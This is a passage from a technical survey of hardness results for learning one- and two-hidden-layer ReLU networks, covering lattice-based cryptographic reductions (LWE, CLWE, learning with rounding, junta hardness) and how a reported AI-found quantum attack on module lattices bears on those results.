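Without conditions on the weight vectors, the known algorithms for signed sums take time exponential in k or worse. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Chen, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every fixed k. Sitan Chen and Shyam Narayanan then improved the dependence on k, as did Diakonikolas and Kane (2023) in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*.

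| Algorithm for signed weights | Running time | At k = 3 | At k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Dou and colleagues | polynomial in d and 1/ε for each fixed k | – | – |
| Chen and Narayanan | (dk/ε)^(O(k²)) | 2 × 10^31 | 10^400 |
| Diakonikolas and Kane | (dk/ε)^(O(k)) | 3 × 10^10 | 10^40 |

The numbers are for d = 100 and ε = 0.1, with the constants in the exponents set to one.

CSQ learners cannot do much better than the last row, because they need d^(Ω(k)) examples or exponentially many queries to learn the hidden-plane networks. A faster algorithm would have to use the labels nonlinearly or exploit individual examples. For example, squaring the labels reveals the hidden plane, but in general such methods may need exponentially more examples as the number of hidden directions grows.

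In October 2026 it was still unknown whether signed sums of ReLUs without biases can be learned from Gaussian inputs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. Bounds on the number of general statistical queries cannot settle this question for the hidden-plane networks. Cryptographic hardness proofs cover signed networks with one hidden layer only if the neurons have biases and the labels contain a little noise.

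### Choosing the inputs

The signed problem can be solved in polynomial time if the learner can choose its own inputs and see the network's output on each. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm by Chen, Klivans and Meka for this setting. The algorithm also handles biases, and its running time and number of queries are polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and bounds on the weights and biases.

Choosing the inputs helps because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Along a straight line through the input space, the output has a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. Crossing neuron i's kink changes the gradient by β_i w_i, up to sign. After locating the kink, a learner can measure the gradient with d + 1 queries on each side. For d = 100 and k = 10, measuring all the neurons this way takes 2,020 queries, plus those needed to locate the kinks. If the network has no biases, the line must avoid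 the origin, where all the kinks coincide. Kinks that nearly coincide make the measurements harder, so a general algorithm needs further steps.

A learner with random Gaussian examples cannot make these measurements, because two random inputs in 100 dimensions are typically about 14 units apart, and many neurons switch on or off between them.

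## Cryptographic hardness under simple input distributions, 2021 to November 2026

A cryptographic proof rules out every polynomial-time learner if its assumption is true, including algorithms that work with individual examples, which lower bounds for statistical query (SQ) learners do not cover. Before 2021, the cryptographic proofs for networks with one hidden layer used inputs made from ciphertexts. Newer proofs apply to Gaussian or uniformly random inputs, and most of them rely on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices.

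### Lattices and noisy equations

A *basis* of a lattice is a set of linearly independent vectors whose whole-number combinations form the lattice. One lattice can have many bases, and a basis of long vectors can hide a short vector in the lattice. In the plane, the vectors (5, 8) and (8, 13) have lengths of about 9 and 15, yet their whole-number combinations include every point with whole-number coordinates, so the shortest nonzero vector has length 1. Repeatedly subtracting the shorter vector from the longer one, as in Euclid's algorithm for common divisors, gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) after six subtractions.

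In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász extended this idea to any dimension. Their LLL algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the vector it returns can be longer than the shortest one by a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension. No known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a much smaller factor.

GapSVP is the matching decision problem of telling whether the shortest nonzero vector of an m-dimensional lattice is shorter than a given number t or at least αt long. A larger factor α makes the problem easier. Cryptographers rely on factors that are polynomial in m and believe that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a quantum one, solves GapSVP for any such factor.

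In *learning with errors* (LWE), there is a secret vector s of m numbers modulo q. Each example consists of a random vector a and the number a·s + e modulo q, where e is a small random error. The task is to distinguish these examples from pairs in which the number is random too. Gaussian elimination would find s if there were no errors, but it multiplies equations by large numbers, which multiplies the errors too. If q is 10,000, an error of 3 in an equation multiplied by 4,000 becomes 12,000, or 2,000 modulo q. By Regev's theorem, a fast algorithm for LWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a polynomial factor.

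In 2021 Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced a continuous version (CLWE) that suits Gaussian inputs. The secret is a random direction w of length 1, and each example is a standard Gaussian vector x with the label

z = γ w·x + ξ modulo 1,

where ξ is small Gaussian noise. Taking a number modulo 1 keeps only its fractional part. The task is to distinguish the labels from uniformly random numbers. For γ ≥ 2√d and polynomially small noise, a fast algorithm for this task would also give a fast quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a polynomial factor.

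### A single periodic neuron

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, used CLWE to prove that the function

f(x) = cos(2πγ w·x)

is hard to learn from Gaussian inputs and slightly noisy labels. Suppose a fast learner could predict such labels a little better than the best constant does, with an advantage of at least one over a polynomial in d. It would solve CLWE as follows:

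1. Replace every label z by cos(2πz). The cosine has period 1 in z, so the whole numbers that "modulo 1" discarded make no difference, and the new label is cos(2πγ w·x + 2πξ).
2. Run the learner on these examples.
3. Measure the predictor's error on fresh examples. If the original labels came from CLWE, it beats the best constant. If they were random, no predictor can.

The proof applies to improper learners and to any polynomial number of examples. It also works if the cosine is replaced with any other function that has period 1 and bounded slope.

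A slow algorithm can learn from little data. Song and colleagues lay a fine grid over the possible directions and choose the direction compatible with the most examples. This takes on the order of d log(γ/β) examples, where β bounds the noise. For d = 100, γ = 20 and β = 0.0001, their formula gives about 54,000 examples and a grid of about 10^365 directions.

Local search gets almost no guidance from the data. At γ = 20, a cosine whose direction is 1 degree from w has a correlation of 0.09 with the target, and one 2 degrees from w has a correlation of only 0.00007. In 100 dimensions, a random direction falls within 2 degrees of w or −w with probability about 10^−145.

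At first sight, the theory of single-index models contradicts this. The cosine has an information exponent of 2, for which the theory gives a sample size of order d. But that theory keeps the target fixed as d grows, while here the frequency grows too. The average of y(xxᵀ − I), the matrix that normally reveals the direction, is

−4π²γ² e^(−2π²γ²) wwᵀ.

The coefficient's magnitude is about 0.07 at γ = 0.5, about 10^−7 at γ = 1 and about 10^−3,425 at γ = 20. The constant in front of d is therefore exponential in d when γ = 2√d.

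### The separation from Barron's bound

The cosine is the sum of two waves with frequencies 2πγw and −2πγw, each with amplitude 1/2, so its Barron norm is C_f = 2πγ. With γ = 2√d, the norm is 4π√d, or about 126 for d = 100.

Gaussian inputs have a length r of about √d, so rC_f is about 4πd. For inputs in a ball of radius r, Barron's risk bound is of order rC_f √(d log n / n). Setting this equal to a target risk ε gives

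n of order d³/ε²,

up to logarithms, with a network of order d²/ε neurons. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million examples if all constants are one. The rare Gaussian inputs outside a slightly larger ball hardly affect the result, since both the labels and a suitably clipped network are bounded.

The problem also stays within Barron's setting when the noise is included. If ξ is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01, the average label at each x is the cosine multiplied by e^(−0.002), so the function to estimate is the same cosine with its amplitude reduced by 0.2%. The remaining noise in the labels averages to zero at every input.

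Exact least squares can therefore learn this class from polynomially many examples. But if GapSVP with polynomial factors is hard for quantum computers, no polynomial-time learner can achieve a squared error even an inverse polynomial below that of the best constant predictor, which is about 0.5. The class is then intractable, even with more data. So under the same assumption, no polynomial-time estimator can match Barron's bound for all functions with a finite C_f, even if it can use any number of examples polynomial in d, C_f and 1/ε.

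### Where lattice reduction succeeds

The hardness of the cosine depends on the noise. If the labels are almost exact, Song and colleagues can recover w in polynomial time from d + 1 examples:

1. The arccosine of a label gives a number u_i between 0 and 1/2 with γ w·x_i = ±u_i + K_i. The sign and the whole number K_i are unknown.
2. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so linear algebra gives numbers λ_i, not all zero, for which Σ λ_i x_i = 0.
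3. Multiplying the equations in the first step by λ_i and adding them up removes w. What remains is Σ ±λ_i u_i + Σ λ_i K_i = 0, a whole-number relation among the 2d + 2 known numbers λ_i u_i and λ_i.
4. LLL finds this relation, because a short whole-number relation corresponds to a short lattice vector.
5. With the signs and the K_i known, w follows from a system of linear equations, up to an overall sign.

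The labels need enough digits to rule out accidental relations. The theorem allows noise of at most e^(−(d log d)³), so for d = 100 the labels must be correct to about 42 million decimal digits, compared with about 16 in standard floating-point numbers.

The lower bounds for learning the cosine with gradient methods and statistical query (SQ) learners hold even without noise. Lattice reduction beats these bounds when there is no noise, as Gaussian elimination does on parities. It also solves phase retrieval with exact labels from d + 1 examples, while approximate message passing needs about 1.128d.

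### Lifting Boolean problems to Gaussian inputs

In the same year, Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi found another route to Gaussian inputs, which needs no label noise. Suppose a function g of d bits is hard to learn when the bits are uniformly random. The sign of each coordinate of a Gaussian vector is a uniformly random bit, so one could ask a network to compute g of the signs. But a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1 when a coordinate changes sign. In outline, the lifting works around this as follows:

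1. A steep ramp converts each coordinate x_i into a bit. It is 0 below −δ, 1 above δ, and rises in between.
2. The next part of the network computes g from these values.
3. A penalty is subtracted from the result. It is large if any coordinate lies within δ of zero, and it falls to nothing once all coordinates are more than 2δ from zero.
4. A final ReLU replaces negative results by 0.

If any coordinate lies on a ramp, the penalty makes the output 0; otherwise, all the bits are exact. An attacker who has only a Boolean example (the bits and the value of g) can therefore turn it into a Gaussian one by drawing a random magnitude for each coordinate, giving it the sign indicated by its bit, and computing the label. With δ = 0.0001 and d = 100, the penalty affects about 1.6% of the examples.

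Daniely and Vardi assume that some pseudorandom generators produce polynomially more bits than they receive, even though each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. This assumption does not involve lattices. Song and colleagues describe the resulting networks as having two hidden layers, while Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, in a later paper, count three.

In 2022 Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka refined the lifting and proved hardness for two hidden layers, assuming that *learning with rounding* is hard. This variant of LWE drops the last digits of a·s modulo q instead of adding a random error. With q = 16 and four possible labels, for example, the values 8 to 11 all get the label 2. Without the random error, the label is a fixed function of a, so a network can compute it exactly. Chen and colleagues named networks with one hidden layer as a main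 open question.

### One hidden layer with Gaussian noise

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can approximate a cosine, and the approximation error can count as part of the label noise. Song and colleagues' hardness result therefore already applies to such networks if small label errors may depend arbitrarily on the input. It leaves open whether the networks are hard to learn without such noise.

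Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that independent Gaussian noise is enough to make learning hard. Their proof modifies the earlier one.

The first change replaces the cosine with a triangle wave of period 1, which rises and falls between −1/4 and 1/4 with slopes of ±1. For any positive whole number R, a network with 4R + 2 ReLUs equals this wave between −R and R and outputs 0 outside that range. All its neurons compute the same weighted sum γ w·x and differ only in their biases, and the output weights alternate in sign. With d = 100 and γ = 20, 482 ReLUs reproduce the wave wherever w·x lies between −6 and 6. The probability that any of a million Gaussian inputs falls outside this range is about 0.2%.

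The second change hides the CLWE noise, which shifts each label by a small amount that depends on the input. Li and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with a much larger standard deviation σ. If the CLWE noise has a standard deviation of at most σ/(100n), the whole sample of n examples is within 0.4% in total variation distance of one with Gaussian noise alone, so a learner's chance of success is nearly the same for both.

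The theorem covers every width that grows faster than √(d log d) and every polynomially small σ. A polynomial-time learner that predicts slightly better than the best constant would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a polynomial approximation factor. The hardness extends to networks of width d^c for every fixed c > 0, because adding Gaussian inputs that the network ignores raises d without changing the task. Adding these inputs also extends the separation from Barron's bound to functions whose norm grows only as d^c.

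These networks depend on a single hidden direction, and a fast algorithm can learn any fixed network of that kind from order d examples. But in Li and colleagues' construction, the number of kinks along that direction grows with d, and the constant factor in the number of examples grows exponentially. The polynomial-time algorithm for positive sums of ReLUs does not apply, because the triangle wave needs biases and output weights of both signs.

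Li and colleagues also covered much smaller noise by combining their proof with a 2022 reduction from ordinary LWE to CLWE by Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. They showed that a fast learner for noise of size 2^(−d^η), with η below 1/2, could be used to solve GapSVP with an approximation factor far below the exponential one LLL achieves. With η = 1/3, for instance, the factor is 2^(O(√m)) in m dimensions.

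Whether one-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn from noiseless labels on Gaussian inputs remains open. The triangle wave is unlikely to settle the question, because a noiseless label y determines γ w·x up to a sign and an unknown multiple of 1/2. This gives the same kind of whole-number relation as the cosine, so lattice reduction would probably find w. A hardness proof without noise would need networks that reveal less about the weighted sum.

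### Two hidden layers without noise

Rounding reveals less, because many values of a·s share each label. But when q is polynomial, the standard reduction from LWE to learning with rounding works only for a number of examples fixed in advance. This is a weakness when proving a class intractable, because the proof must cover learners that use any polynomial number of examples.

*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, November 2026) removed this limit with a different rounding rule. The secret s has N entries modulo an odd prime q, and each input is a uniformly random matrix of such numbers with N columns. Multiplying the matrix by s modulo q gives a list u. The rule takes certain sums and differences of the entries of u, divides each by q, rounds down and adds up the results modulo q to get the label. In a toy version where q = 3 and u has three entries, the combinations are u₁ + u₃, u₂ −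 u₁ + u₃ and u₃ − u₂. For u = (2, 2, 2) they equal 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by 3 and rounding down gives 1, 0 and 0, so the label is 1.

The security proof turns LWE equations, which contain errors, into examples with exact labels:

1. Group the equations into a matrix A and a list b = As + e, where e contains the errors.
2. Choose a random whole-number matrix Q and a random list v without looking at the data. Replace A by QA and b by Qb + v. The errors become Qe + v. Since Q is invertible modulo q, the new matrix is still uniformly random.
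3. Choose Q and v from a distribution that makes the new errors almost uniform over all lists with label 0.
4. Every list modulo q is the sum of exactly one list with label 0 and a multiple of a fixed list that sets the label. Rounding therefore absorbs the new errors, and a last random step produces inputs with exact labels.

Most of the paper is about the third step, because the reduction has to reshape the errors without having access to them. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has verified the reduction from lattice problems to the rounded labels.

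When the matrix entries are placed on a uniform grid, polynomial-size ReLU networks with two hidden layers can compute these labels. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore learn these networks from noiseless examples if GapSVP and a related problem on general lattices are hard for quantum computers. This holds for improper learners and for quantum learners that receive ordinary random examples. The networks and the value of q do not depend on how many examples a learner requests.

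Exhaustive search needs only order N examples. With N = 100 and q = 101, more than 10^200 secrets are possible, but a typical wrong secret matches each label with probability 1/101, so slightly more than 100 examples usually rule out nearly all the wrong ones. Qian's networks thus show the full separation between data and computing time for exact labels on a simple input distribution, but they use a second hidden layer.

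### Decision trees as sums of ReLUs

A second paper from November 2026, *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026), gives a strong result for one hidden layer and exact labels, but only for specially constructed Boolean inputs. Vardi studies κ-juntas, which are functions of d bits that depend on only κ of them. A decision tree with at most 2^κ leaves can compute any κ-junta.

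Vardi does not state a result for ReLU networks, but one follows directly. A decision tree outputs 1 if the input reaches a leaf with label 1. Each input reaches only one leaf, so the output is a sum with one term per such leaf, and each term checks the conditions on the path to it. A single ReLU can do this. The conjunction "x₁ is 1 and x₄ is 0" equals max(0, x₁ − x₄) on bits. A tree that first reads x₁, then outputs the opposite of x₄ if x₁ is 1 and outputs x₂ otherwise, is

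max(0, x₁ − x₄) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Longer conjunctions also need a bias, which can come from an extra input bit that always equals 1. Every output weight is 1. The argument also works for squared error, because rounding a predictor with a squared error of at most 1/40 gives the wrong bit at most 10% of the time.

So if κ-juntas are intractable to learn, then positive sums of at most 2^κ ReLUs without biases are too. The October 2026 algorithm learns networks of this kind in polynomial time from Gaussian inputs. The results are compatible because Vardi's inputs are far from Gaussian, and together they show how much the algorithm depends on its input distribution.

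Like Klivans and Sherstov's proof, Vardi's uses Regev's cipher, but it does even more of the decryption when preparing the inputs. Decryption multiplies a vector by the secret. Vardi splits this vector into blocks and lists each block's product with every possible value of the corresponding piece of the secret. The true secret determines which entry in each list decryption uses. In a toy version with a secret of four numbers modulo 16 and blocks of two, each list has 256 entries. The input has 2,052 bits, and decryption depends on only 12 of them.

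Larger blocks reduce the number of relevant bits but lengthen the lists exponentially, so the proof must assume that LWE takes more than polynomial time. One version assumes that no algorithm solves LWE with a secret of m numbers in time 2^(O(m^b)), for some fixed b between 1/2 and 1. With b = 2/3, κ-juntas are intractable once κ is of order √(log d) · (log log d)². The corresponding ReLU networks have fewer than d^c neurons for every fixed c > 0, when d is large. Under the stronger assumption that LWE takes time exponential in m, the width only has to grow slightly faster than every fixed power of log d.

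*Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (Lin and Vasudevan, October 2026) gives an algorithm that comes close to refuting this stronger assumption. The algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(O(m/log log m)) when the errors are much smaller than any fixed power of m. Vardi's errors are of order √m, so it does not apply to them. Extending it to errors of that size would refute only the stronger assumption, because m/log log m eventually exceeds m^b for every b below 1.

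Vardi leaves open whether juntas or decision trees are hard to learn from uniformly random bits.

### Anthropic's lattice algorithm

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an AI model, that attacks some of the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the findings before publication. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm applies to *module lattices*, which have extra algebraic structure.

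Ring-LWE is an example of this structure. In ordinary LWE, every equation has its own random vector. In the usual form of ring-LWE, one random vector generates the vectors for a whole group of equations. Each new vector shifts the previous one's entries one place to the right and moves the last entry to the front with its sign reversed, so (1, 2, 3, 4) is followed by (−4, 1, 2, 3), (−3, −4, 1, 2) and (−2, −3, −4, 1). Practical systems use ring-LWE because this saves space and time, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

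The degree D is the length of such a vector, and the rank is the number of structured blocks. For a fixed rank, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, taking D^(O(log D)) steps. If the exponent were exactly log₂ D, doubling D from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the running time only from 2^100 to 2^121. The running time also grows steeply with the rank. US standards keep D at 256 and raise the rank to increase security, and CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even on the smallest versions.

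Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards some of Anthropic's other results as strengthening the case for these lattices. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) expected cryptographers to fall back on ordinary LWE for the same reason.

Nearly all the lattice-based learning results above rest on general lattices, so the new algorithm does not affect them.

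| Intractable class | Inputs | Label noise | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic neurons (Song and colleagues) | Gaussian | Small, depends on the input | General lattices |
| ReLU networks with one hidden layer and biases (Li and colleagues) | Gaussian | Small, Gaussian | General lattices |
| ReLU networks with two hidden layers (Qian) | Uniform on a grid | None | General lattices |
| Decision trees, hence narrow positive ReLU sums (Vardi) | Constructed bits | None | Ordinary LWE, subexponential hardness |
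| Constant-depth threshold circuits (Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram) | Uniform bits | None | Ring-LWE |

The attack most threatens the result in the last row. In 2021 Srinivasan Arunachalam, Alex Grilo and Aarthi Sundaram proved that, if ring-LWE is hard for quantum computers, no polynomial-time quantum algorithm can learn constant-depth networks of threshold neurons on uniformly random bits, even if it can query the network in quantum superposition. A quasi-polynomial algorithm does not refute this assumption if "hard" means only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. But wherever the attack applies, the same argument can no longer prove that quantum learners need more than quasi-polynomial time. CIRG expects the attack to improve. A polynomial-time version for the relevant rings would refute the assumption, and the theorem would no longer show that learning these networks is hard.

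Qian's work offers a partial replacement. Constant-depth threshold networks can also compute the rounded labels, so they are hard to learn under an assumption about general lattices. The proof covers learners that receive random examples, but not learners that can query the network.

Ring-LWE is a safer assumption for learners on ordinary computers. Anthropic found no improved classical attack on mainstream lattice systems of either kind. CIRG mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they are only slightly faster than exponential. They threaten theorems that assume structured lattice problems take exponential time, but not theorems that assume only that these problems take more than polynomial time.

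Small networks could remain hard to learn even if someone found a fast quantum algorithm for general lattice problems. Such an algorithm would remove GapSVP as evidence that LWE is hard, because Regev's reduction is itself a quantum algorithm. But the reduction from LWE to CLWE by Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan runs on an ordinary computer, and so do Li and colleagues' steps from CLWE to ReLU networks. Networks with one hidden layer and slightly noisy labels would therefore remain intractable for ordinary computers as long as LWE does.
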